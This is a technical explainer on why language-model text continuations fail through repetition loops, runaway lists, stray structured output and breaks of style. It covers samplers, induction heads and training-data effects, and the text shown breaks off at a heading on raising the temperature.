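# How language-model text continuation fails: repetition, spurious structured output and incoherent joins to human text

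## How a language model continues a text, and four ways it goes wrong

A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on very large collections of documents, after which it can continue a document from its opening. Most uses of language models, including chatbots, rely on this task, called text continuation. The text given to the model, often written by a person, is the *prefix*. The text the model adds is the *continuation*, and the point where the two meet is the *join*.

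A good model's continuation of a text can be hard to tell from human writing. When a continuation fails, it tends to fail in one of four ways. The model repeats a sentence over and over, keeps a list going after it has run out of things to list, breaks into computer data or exam questions halfway through a story, or continues in prose whose voice or subject has little to do with the opening. Following the procedure by hand helps show why these failures can happen.

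### One token at a time

First, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which come from a fixed vocabulary and are often words or parts of words. In *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, the string " tokenization" splits into " token" and "ization". Qwen's vocabulary has about 151,000 tokens, and a typical token covers three or four characters of English. The space before a word is part of that word's first token, which causes trouble when a prefix stops partway through a token.

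Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate rule, the *sampler*, picks one. The chosen token joins the end of the text, the model computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle starts again. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text, with a prefix of m tokens and a continuation of n, as a product of these single steps:

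P(x₁ … xₘ₊ₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₘ₊ₙ | x₁ … xₘ₊ₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The formula treats the person's words and the model's words alike, so from the second generated token onwards the model is also continuing its own text. The formula has no term for a plan, and chosen tokens are never revised. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that the procedure does not check a paragraph for repetition.

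The sampler matters more than one might expect. Suppose a prefix ends with the sentence "Nobody complained." and, to keep the arithmetic short, only seven tokens can come next. The model's probabilities in this table are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " The" | 42% | 100% | 64.9% | 45.7% |
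| " We" | 24% | 0 | 21.2% | 26.1% |
| " Then" | 15% | 0 | 8.3% | 16.3% |
| " Nobody" | 11% | 0 | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| line break | 5% | 0 | 0.9% | 0 |
| opening brace | 2% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| end of text | 1% | 0 | under 0.1% | 0 |

Pure sampling draws the next token from the model's unmodified probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same prefix always gets the same continuation. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one before drawing. At t = 0.5, this means squaring each probability. The 0.42 for " The" becomes 0.1764, the seven squares add up to 0.2716, and the new probability is 0.1764 / 0.2716, or 64.9%. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the tokens that were already more probable, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even.

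Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p at 90%, the top three tokens here fall short at 81%, and the fourth brings the total to 92%. The sampler keeps those four, divides their probabilities by 0.92 and gives every other token a probability of zero. Top-k sampling, a cruder method, keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Holtzman and colleagues object that no fixed number suits every position, since some positions have hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two.

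In their best-known demonstration, Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, a human-written opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. They generated one continuation with beam search, which looks for the most probable whole sequence by carrying many candidates forward at once (32 in this case). It reached the name of a Mexican university and then repeated the name until it reached the length limit. Pure sampling produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a stray "Lunch, marge." Holtzman and colleagues attribute the second result to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get picked often. The invented table also has a small tail. Pure sampling picks a token outside the top four 8% of the time, and if every step had this distribution, the probability of doing so at least once in ten steps would be 57%.

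The last row of the table is the *end-of-text token*, which developers place between documents when they pack many into one long training sequence. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, describes sequences of 2,048 tokens in which the model can infer from this token that the documents on either side are unrelated. During generation, the program stops when the sampler picks the token or when the text reaches a set length limit. Top-p sampling at 0.9 excludes the token here, so the invented text cannot end at this point even though the model gives ending a 1% probability. Generation can also stop too early. When Holtzman and colleagues widened beam search to 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the unicorn prefix.

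### Continuing a document and answering a request

Training on documents alone produces a *base model*. Developers turn it into a *chat model* by training it further on instructions and suitable responses. Both generate text one token at a time, but they are likely to continue the same text very differently.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares GPT-3, a base model, with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing, in a few sentences, for a six-year-old. InstructGPT gave one. GPT-3 produced more prompts, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI at the time, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a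 random webpage". Such a line could well belong to a set of exercises, so GPT-3's output is a fair guess about the document, though useless as an answer.

By OpenAI's account, the further training in this case took less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. Developers also train a chat model on input in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, show how much a model's output depends on this template. With the template in place, models tend to answer the line "Let's think step by step." with a short question asking what the user would like to think through. Without it, the models they tested treat such openings as the start of a document and continue with programming problems, fiction or Bible study. So a chat model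 can also continue a text if someone leaves out the template. Another way to get a continuation is *prefill*, which means placing the opening in the model's own turn and letting the model carry on from it.

A reply may change the voice, add headings, use bullet points and close with an offer of more help, but a continuation of someone's short story fails if it does any of these, even if every sentence in it is good.

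### Four bad continuations of one prefix

The prefix and continuations below are invented examples, not output from an experiment. The prefix:

> The ferry was late again on Thursday, but nobody complained. Mr Dunne had put the folding chairs out on the quay, and by nine there were eleven of us sitting in them, not saying much.

A model might go on like this:

> Nobody complained about the cold. Nobody complained. Nobody complained.

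This is a *verbatim loop*, in which the model keeps repeating the same span of tokens word for word. Here it repeats the last sentence of the prefix, which the human author wrote. Counting loops needs a cut-off. Kwon and Zou require a phrase of at least ten characters that occurs at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. By that rule, the passage above is clearly a loop, but a single extra "Nobody complained." would not be.

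A list fails more gradually:

> There was plenty to look at: the gulls, the crab pots, the harbour wall, the fishing boats, the boats, the small boats, the boats by the wall, the boats, the other boats, the boats, the boats,

The first four entries are fine. After that, the text still looks like a list, but its entries add nothing new. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, call this a *soft loop*. Their software looks for four or more consecutive lines that are identical, ignoring numbering and capitalization. Small variations such as "the small boats" would escape detection for a while. So would a list that runs too long by inventing new entries, which is the same failure in a form that is harder to detect.

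The third continuation leaves prose altogether:

> {"id": 4471, "title": "Late ferry", "category": "travel", "sentiment": "neutral", "rating": 3}

This is JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. The line is well formed and on topic. The fault is *spurious structure*, a format that nothing in the prefix called for. A four-star review of the folding chairs would be another example. If the prefix had ended with "The harbour office keeps its records like this:", the JSON would be a sensible continuation.

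The last one is the easiest to miss:

> Ferry delays affect thousands of passengers every year. They can cause significant stress for commuters, and operators are increasingly turning to real-time data to improve the customer experience.

The continuation is grammatical prose about ferries, but it drops the narrator, Thursday and Mr Dunne, and reads like a brochure. This is a break of style. In a break of topic, the dry first-person voice would continue, but the eleven people on the quay would become a football team in Ohio without explanation. Readers can detect either break by comparing the continuation with the text before it, but might find nothing wrong if they saw only the continuation.

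The categories overlap. JSON in the middle of a memoir also breaks the style, but it makes sense to reserve "break of style" for continuations that remain ordinary prose, because punctuation is enough to identify a format but not a voice. A runaway list differs from spurious structure in that the prefix may well call for a list, and the fault is that the list doesn't stop. One fault can also occur inside another. Chen and Wang (2026) report in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that open models (those whose parameters anyone can download) sometimes repeat a line inside JSON until they reach the length limit. In their tests at default settings, prompts for prose led to loops in none of Qwen3-4B's generations and 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's, while prompts for structured output led to loops in 21% and 16% respectively. A model that has slipped into a data format may therefore be more likely to start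 looping, although Chen and Wang didn't test this directly, because their prompts asked for structured output.

Factual errors and dull prose can look like continuation failures, but they are separate defects. If the continuation had Mr Dunne's ferry cross the Atlantic in ten minutes, that would be a factual error, but the paragraph could still continue the prefix perfectly. Lazaridis and colleagues note that an answer with no loop in it may still be incomplete or wrong. "After a while the ferry came and we all got on" is dull, but it moves the story along in the right voice.

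Deliberate repetition is the hard case to distinguish from a model's failure, because both can consist of the same words. Hymns have refrains, and a writer might repeat "Nobody complained." at the end of the next paragraph, after something that deserved a complaint. Ordinary language also repeats names and common words all the time, which is why Sebastian Raschka is cautious about samplers that penalise repeated tokens. One or two repeats of a phrase don't show whether the model has failed, but what follows is better evidence. In more than 96% of the cases that Kwon and Zou found, the repetition continued until the model reached its length limit, and very few human refrains go on like that.

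### What the developers reported, and what has lasted

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed "repetitive text" and "unnatural topic switching" among the model's failures, along with factual errors such as describing fires that burn under water. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones.

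Brown and colleagues wrote that samples from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, sometimes "repeat themselves semantically at the document level", lose coherence over long passages, contradict themselves and contain "non-sequitur sentences or paragraphs". Such samples repeat ideas more than strings, and they break from the topic in the middle of a text as well as at its start. Neither account of the models' weaknesses mentions runaway lists or spurious formats, though GPT-3's answer to the moon-landing prompt is close to being both.

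Scale and better training have not removed these faults from open models. Kwon and Zou tested sixteen open models, all trained beyond the base stage, by giving them openings as short as "Actually," without a chat template. They found repeated text in 6.8% of the outputs. Alibaba's Qwen models often drifted into multiple-choice exam questions, and one output from a DeepSeek model was a chat log in JSON. Most of the sixteen models date from 2024 and 2025. Lazaridis and colleagues found loops in Google's newer Gemma 4 models when they asked for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations, and sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. They deliberately included several prompts that cause trouble, so their rates are weak evidence of how often everyday requests produce loops.

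Breaks of style are harder to identify in this record, because an opening like "Actually," has hardly any style to break and a request for a list of constellations has no human voice to continue. Kwon and Zou deliberately used only open models, because a company that sells access to a closed model may add hidden instructions or edit the output.

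## Why models begin to repeat themselves

Language models often fall into loops under greedy decoding, even though they are trained to predict text written by people, who hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a rate of 0.02% for such repeats in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words.

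The classic figures come from Holtzman and colleagues, who had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents, up to 40 tokens each, until it ended the document or reached 200 tokens. They counted a text as stuck if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. The table also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 12.38 means the tokens had a typical probability of 1/12.38, or about 8%, and a perplexity of 1.5 means about 67%.

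| Source of the text | Texts stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |

Beam search found bad text to which the model assigned a much higher probability than human writing, so the problem was not that the search missed better text with a higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this comes from how people communicate. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers avoid stating the obvious, so nobody would write a text made of the most predictable word at every step. Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models with the same training objective would solve the problem. But their conjecture accounts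 for bland text as well as loops, so it doesn't explain why the most probable text should be repetitive rather than just bland.

Repetition can be rare in human text and still be what a search for the most probable text finds, which resolves part of the puzzle. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable single sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, which is about five times as probable as any particular sequence with six heads and four tails, but it turns up in only 0.6% of runs. Consistent with this, when GPT-2 sampled from its unmodified probabilities, it looped about as rarely as people do.

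A related bias appears even when a model is predicting the next word of human text rather than its own. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that the model's predicted next word had already occurred in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next word. Correct probabilities could produce some of that gap, since the best single guess is often a common word. But words in a text affect each other, unlike coin tosses.

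### Each copy makes the next more likely

Xu and colleagues measured what a copy does by feeding repetitions to a model by hand. The model had 750 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 Large, and had learned from Wikitext-103. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. With the sentence "I love oranges.", for example, one comparison is between

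P(oranges | I love) and P(oranges | I love oranges. I love)

Xu and colleagues measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens, using 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In all three sets, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With further copies, the average probability kept rising and then levelled off. The share of tokens that had both gained probability and become the model's top choice, which is the token greedy decoding picks, followed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues call this *self-reinforcement*. It occurred even for nonsense such as a string beginning "fría backed rounds Manganiello". Holtzman and colleagues had already seen the same feedback for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length.

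Sentences with a higher initial probability became more likely at a faster rate as they were repeated, and their probability levelled off at a high value after a few copies. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to repetition, because it builds sentences from the model's top choices.

Self-reinforcement explains how a loop grows much better than how it starts. A token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1% is ten times as likely but still improbable, so the increase alone doesn't explain the first repetition. Self-reinforcement also doesn't explain why repetition makes further repetition more likely in a model that has seen almost no repeated sentences. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a simple shortcut of copying whatever followed the current words when they appeared earlier.

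### How a model copies

Researchers have found a mechanism that does this. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Every position in the text has a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and each layer adds to those numbers. *Attention heads* are the parts of a layer that move information between positions. At the current token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier position and brings in information mainly from the positions with the most weight.

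*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads, called *induction heads*, that complete the pattern [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are. For example, if a text reads " Nobody complained about the cold. Nobody", an induction head raises the probability that the next token is " complained".

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* has added to each position some information about the token before it. The position of " complained" therefore carries a trace of " Nobody".
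2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, " Nobody", with these traces. The position of " complained" matches and receives most of the weight.
3. The head copies the identity of that token forward, which raises the score of " complained" as the next token.
4. If the sampler picks " complained", the same process now favours " about", then " the", then " cold".

The head depends on the traces left by the other head in the earlier layer. Without them, it could find the earlier " Nobody" but not the token after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, calls the pair an induction circuit, which is enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model. Since the procedure works on any tokens, it would also explain why Xu's random strings reinforced themselves.

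Training presumably produces induction heads because they are useful. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that the heads form during a short period early on, at the same time as the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of that ability. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational.

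The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory called "induction head toxicity". On this theory, a model loops when its induction heads contribute so much to the final scores that they outweigh the other heads, and nearly all the probability goes to the copied token. But the same heads are also active in good text, so their presence alone can't explain why one text loops and another doesn't. Something else would have to determine when they dominate.

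Nearly every head also seems to contribute to copying. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites an experiment that removed heads one by one, starting with those that seemed to copy least. Copying ability fell almost linearly from the first removals. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found other induction heads that copy whole words and their meaning. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied verbatim. They studied copying rather than loops, but if the result also holds for loops, disabling the token-level heads might turn a verbatim loop into a soft one.

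### Words that many others lead into

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, attribute repetition to language itself. They start from a Markov model, in which the next word depends only on the current one, and define a word's *inflow* as the sum of its probabilities of following each word in the vocabulary. If "of" follows each of "edge", "end", "top" and "side" 80% of the time, those four words alone give it an inflow of 3.2. High-inflow words are easy to return to, and each time a Markov model returns to a word, the probabilities for the next word are the same as before, so the model can repeat itself without copying earlier text.

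Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability as

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

B is the table of next-word probabilities. Each diagonal entry of B²ᵏ is the chance of being back at the starting word after 2k steps, enough to go round a loop of k words twice. The trace, tr, adds these chances over the vocabulary. ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. Under greedy decoding only one word can follow, so ζn is 1, the denominator no longer shrinks the terms and R can be infinite. Fu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on R that rises with inflow. A higher limit allows more repetition, but doesn't by itself show that more will occur.

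To test this in practice, they merged high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. At similar perplexity, repeated word sequences fell to 15.6%, from 19.5% for top-p sampling with ordinary tokens. But their own sample output still contains a soft loop, in which the same battalion takes part in Operation Iraqi Freedom in April, January, March and April 1971 in four consecutive sentences.

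The Markov assumption is a serious weakness. In a Markov model, a token is exactly as probable in the hundredth copy of a sentence as in the second, but Xu and colleagues measured a steady rise in probability. Fu and colleagues extend their result to models with a longer memory, but only if the extra context changes the probabilities by small random amounts, whereas self-reinforcement changes them in one direction.

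Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, checked whether inflow predicts where repetition settles. Each chain starts with two random tokens and repeatedly adds the most probable next token given only the last two, until it settles into a pattern. In 12 of the 13 models that allowed the comparison, the most common endpoint was in the top tenth of tokens by inflow. However, common tokens usually have high inflow. When Zúñiga compared each endpoint with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, its inflow stood out in only one model. Chains seem to end at common tokens, whether or not their inflow is unusual for their frequency.

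### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that models repeat because their training texts do. They use a measure called rep-2, the share of two-word sequences that are duplicates:

rep-2 = 1 − (distinct two-word sequences) / (all two-word sequences)

Researchers sorted the texts in each of five datasets by rep-2, split each dataset into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on every part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold. This is a correlation, and repetitive texts may differ from others in other ways, such as containing more lists.

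To test for a causal effect, Li and colleagues trained a model on full datasets but randomly hid repeated word sequences from its attention, so that it had to predict the next words without them. On Wikitext-103, with greedy decoding, rep-2 fell from 47.05% to 9.78%, compared with 3.56% for human text. Hiding an equal number of random words reduced it only to 38.33%. Hiding the repeated sequences also made the model worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26.

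A further experiment indicates what it had lost. Li and colleagues hid earlier occurrences of words from an ordinary GPT-2 model and measured how well it predicted the later ones. Predictions of grammatical words like "the" were unaffected, but the probability of words tied to the text's subject dropped noticeably. An article about a battalion keeps mentioning the battalion, so a model that copies will predict it better. A plausible answer to the original puzzle is that copying names and terms helps a model predict Wikipedia text thousands of times for every sentence the text repeats in full, and a general copying procedure has no built-in rule to stop at the end of a name.

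Li and colleagues also claim that repetition in the data underlies the rival explanations. They applied Fu's treatment, merging high-inflow pairs, only to those pairs that also recur within a text. This affected 8.1% of training words instead of 31.1% and worked almost as well, with a rep-2 of 43.62% against 41.91%. Merging an equally large random selection of high-inflow pairs made repetition worse, with a rep-2 of 52.41%. They also tried Xu's remedy, which trains a model on artificially repeated sentences and penalises it unless each copy is less probable than the one before. Rep-2 fell only to 44.24%, although Xu and colleagues reported a significant reduction in their own tests.

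Training data also seem to affect repetition after pretraining. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on three sets of instructions and responses. Before fine-tuning, the model's output had a rep-2 of 47.79%. This fell to 15.08% after training on a set with a rep-2 of 5.54%, but rose to 54.10% after training on a more repetitive set, with a rep-2 of 10.31%. Teaching a model to follow instructions may therefore reduce loops largely because the example responses contain little repetition.

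This is strong evidence that what a model learns from repeated words causes much of its looping. It is weaker evidence that the data itself is to blame, because the main experiment restricted the model's attention and left the text unchanged. That result supports the copying explanation equally well.

Vera Zúñiga gives a second reason for caution. The Pythia and GPT-Neo families of transformers were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. In the two-token test, 43.2% of starting points led Pythia-160M to a token that then repeated forever, compared with 5.2% for GPT-Neo-125M, and the gap persisted in larger versions. Chains in the larger GPT-Neo models usually reached a line break, as in Pythia, but didn't stay there. So the same data need not produce the same behaviour. However, showing a model only two tokens is very artificial, and nine tokens of preceding text were enough to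 change the results. Vera Zúñiga accepts that such a comparison cannot refute a training experiment.

### What a model learns first

Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, link repetition to the order in which a model learns. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 1,000 passages from Wikitext-103 and checked its predictions during training. Early on, its top choice at about 90% of positions was a token that had already appeared in the passage. It learned to predict new tokens later in training.

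Developers often stop training when performance on unseen text stops improving. Here that happened at step 1,500, when the model still predicted far too many repeats. By the end of training, around step 6,000, its output repeated at closer to the human rate, but the model had fitted its small training set so closely that its continuations no longer made much sense as follow-ons to the prefix. On this account, a model loops because it still relies on a simple strategy it learned early and hasn't learned enough of the harder ones.

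Guan and Huang also tested why the trouble extends to whole sentences. They trained models on three datasets of 20,000 examples and counted how many greedy continuations got stuck:

| Training examples | Continuations stuck in a loop |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Wikipedia passages | 60.42% |
| Thirty unrelated sentences each | 96.04% |
| Thirty unrelated sentences each, with at most one token shared among any five neighbours | 1.67% |

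Earlier work found that preceding text helped a model predict repeated tokens from up to about 160 tokens away, but new tokens from only up to about 50. One conjecture is that beyond about a sentence, the model has learned little except that words recur. When a model is trained on unrelated sentences, the only connection between them left to learn is that common words recur, and loops become nearly universal. Loops almost disappear when that connection is removed too.

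The last row shows that undertraining alone isn't enough to cause looping, because a model of the same kind hardly looped when its data contained nothing to copy. Guan and Huang used only GPT-2, and warn that much larger models may differ. Li and colleagues found that repetition in Meta's OPT models fell sharply with size up to 6.7 billion parameters and much less after that, and was still common at 66 billion.

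### Natural and prompted loops

The studies so far mostly treat loops as a single phenomenon. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared loops that arise on their own with loops induced by repeated text in the prompt. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue each for up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding. The model ended up in a loop in 82% of cases. For each of these loops, they then prompted the model with two copies of the repeated text, which led it to produce the same loop.

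In natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the first cycle. In prompted loops of the same words, the probability started low and climbed steeply once the text contained two copies.

Attention heads also behaved differently in natural and prompted loops. Mahaut and Franzon estimated how far each head favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads were active in both conditions, but in natural loops they peaked abruptly at the second cycle, when there were two identical stretches of text to match. Before that, many heads across the network each favoured the loop to some extent. In prompted loops, a few heads strongly favoured repetition, most had little effect and some favoured breaking the loop.

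Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins through this diffuse process and sets off the copying process after a couple of cycles. If they are right, induction heads may do more to continue loops than to start them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they examined what each head favoured but did not disable any heads to see whether the loop would still form. The comparison of probabilities is also somewhat uneven. They selected natural prompts that led to loops, but did not select the single copy used to start prompted loops in this way. When a loop didn't begin at once, they added the model's own text to the natural prompt until it did. High confidence from the start is partly to be expected with prompts chosen this way.

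Other researchers have looked for the internal signals of repetition and tried to switch them off. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many separate *features*, only a few of which are active at once. They searched the middle and final layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, where their tests had found the largest contributions to repetition. In one layer of GPT-2 Small, strengthening the features they identified raised a repetition score from 0.37 to 0.72 on questions that ask for lists, while strengthening other features left it at 0.37.

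That first result is nearly circular, since Yao and colleagues defined a repetition feature as one that produces a high repetition score when strengthened. Turning the features off is a better test, and it lowered the score to 0.19. On simple factual questions, where the score was already only 0.18, turning them off made almost no difference. The features therefore seem to contribute to repetition when it occurs. They were most often associated with names, time and mathematics, and names were the most likely to cause repetition, which is consistent with Li's finding about subject words.

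Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, found signs of repetition much earlier in the network. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream from one cycle of a loop to the next, used these changes to choose a layer, and weakened the parts of the stream that changed most. The chosen layers were shallow, and the treatment reduced loop rates by 57% on average, though results varied widely. In LLaVA-7B, a model that accepts images, the loop rate for doctored images fell from 88% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the rate for one set of loop-inducing prompts fell only from 32% to 28%.

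"Early" here refers to the model's first layers, not to the start of a loop. Zhang and colleagues located the signal by analysing texts that were already repeating, most of them produced by deliberate attacks. Their results are compatible with Yao's, because a signal that starts in a shallow layer can grow stronger in later ones. But they provide little evidence about what causes the first repetition in an ordinary continuation of human text.

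### Which explanations compete

The explanations from Holtzman, Xu, Olsson, Li and Guan can all be right, because they describe different stages of one process. Human text contains many repeated names and terms, so training rewards copying. The model learns to copy early, partly by forming induction heads. Copying makes a sentence more probable once it has occurred, and a sampler that favours the most probable token turns this into a loop. Vera Zúñiga cites research that links two of these stages by showing that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training data governs whether induction heads form. But other work cited there found that too much duplicated data damages the same heads.

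Fu's account, that loops come mainly from words that are easy to return to, fits less well with the experiments on repeated sentences. Those experiments show that a model's memory of earlier copies matters a great deal, whereas under Fu's account it would hardly matter. Such high-inflow words may still make it easier for short loops to start.

Researchers also disagree about whether training data are the fundamental cause, as Li and colleagues hold, or one cause among several. The contrast between Pythia and GPT-Neo weakly favours the second view. Mahaut and Franzon's results conflict with any account in which induction heads alone both start and sustain a loop. How a loop starts is less well understood than how it continues. Why loops are so hard to leave and how far repetition penalties help are separate questions, and the answers depend heavily on the sampler.

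### Why the last sentence of the prefix is at risk

When a model has just begun to write, the only text it can copy is the prefix. The experiments suggest that the prefix's last sentence is a likely candidate, though the argument from here on is partly inference.

The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested human-written sentences from Wikipedia and books. When a sentence was repeated immediately, most of its tokens were more probable the second time. The last sentence of a prefix likewise comes immediately before the text the model generates. The study didn't compare this effect with that of sentences further back. Guan and Huang found that text more than about 100 tokens away adds little to GPT-2's predictions, which gives some reason to expect nearby sentences to have more influence.

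The induction circuit may also make a model more likely to repeat the last sentence of a short prefix than that of a long one. The two-sentence prefix about the ferry runs "… but nobody complained. Mr Dunne had put the folding chairs out …" and ends with "not saying much." The current token is the final full stop. The only earlier full stop comes after "complained" and is followed by " Mr". An induction head would therefore favour " Mr", then " Dunne", then " had", and so begin the last sentence again. A longer prefix would contain more full stops, each followed by a different opening, and these openings would compete with that of the last sentence.

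However, raising a token's probability doesn't necessarily make it the top choice. The model may not repeat the human sentence, because human sentences contain surprising words, and the predictable sentences that greedy decoding produces reinforce themselves faster. A short, plain last sentence such as "Nobody complained." should be more likely to be repeated than one with folding chairs in it. Often the model first writes a bland sentence of its own and repeats that instead. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the prefix describes the rim of a lunar crater. The model wrote one new sentence about the crater's age and another about its location, then repeated the one about location.

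## Why a loop persists, and what samplers can do about it

Suppose a model has written "Nobody complained." ten times in a row. It could still write something else at every step, so over thousands of tokens it has many chances to leave the loop. Chen and Wang calculated how likely a loop is to continue once it has begun.

### The chance of another copy

While a loop continues, the text is completely predictable. After ten copies of a sentence, only one text is possible, so the model's probabilities for the next step are fixed numbers. Anyone can find them by feeding the copies to the model. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in one copy, after any changes the sampler makes to them, gives the chance Q of completing that copy. The chance that a loop with k copies continues for at least m more is

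P(at least m more copies) = Qₖ × Qₖ₊₁ × … × Qₖ₊ₘ₋₁

where Qₖ is the chance of completing the next copy when the text already contains k.

If a repeated sentence has ten tokens and each has a probability of 99.9%, the probability of another copy, Q, is about 99%. If Q stays at 99%, the chance of at least 50 more copies is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At 90%, the chance is about 0.5%. The average number of further copies is Q/(1 − Q), which is 99 when Q is 99% and 9 when Q is 90%. Self-reinforcement pushes Q towards 1, where small increases make a loop much longer.

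Chen and Wang measured these probabilities in eleven open chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using sentences from English and Chinese Wikipedia and hand-written lines of dialogue, lists and code, repeated up to 200 times. After 200 copies, the median chance that pure sampling would leave the loop during the next copy ranged from 10% in Llama-3.2-3B to about 0.016% in Qwen3-8B. At Qwen3-8B's rate, a loop would last for thousands of copies.

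### How a sampler locks a loop

Top-p sampling can reduce a small chance of leaving a loop to zero. At a p of 0.9, if the loop's next token has a probability of 90% or more, the sampler keeps only that token, even though the others may share almost 10% of the probability. Chen and Wang call this a *lock*. Top-p was meant to cut off unlikely tokens that derail a text, but inside a loop only those tokens can end the repetition.

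A sampler locks a position in a loop when it leaves the loop token as the only possible choice. Pure sampling never does this, because it excludes no tokens. Greedy decoding does it whenever the loop token is the most probable one. Min-p sampling keeps only tokens that have at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. With that fraction at 0.1, a position locks once the loop token is more than ten times as probable as the next most probable token.

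The sampler can leave the loop at any unlocked token, so a copy locks only when every token in it does. The median token was above the threshold from the first repetition, but the least certain tokens took longer to reach it. The number of repetitions needed to lock half of the sentences ranged from 5 to 71, depending on the model.

But locks account for only part of the problem. Chen and Wang also had models write freely from 24 prompts for structured output, such as JSON, tables and logs, with 15 attempts per prompt and a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, 59 of Qwen3-4B's 360 outputs and 54 of Llama-3.1-8B's looped until they reached the limit. With truncation turned off and the temperature still at 0.6, no loop could lock, but 53 of Qwen's outputs and 40 of Llama's still looped to the limit. When the chance of leaving a loop is tiny, a model often fails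 to leave it within 3,000 tokens.

### Raising the temperature

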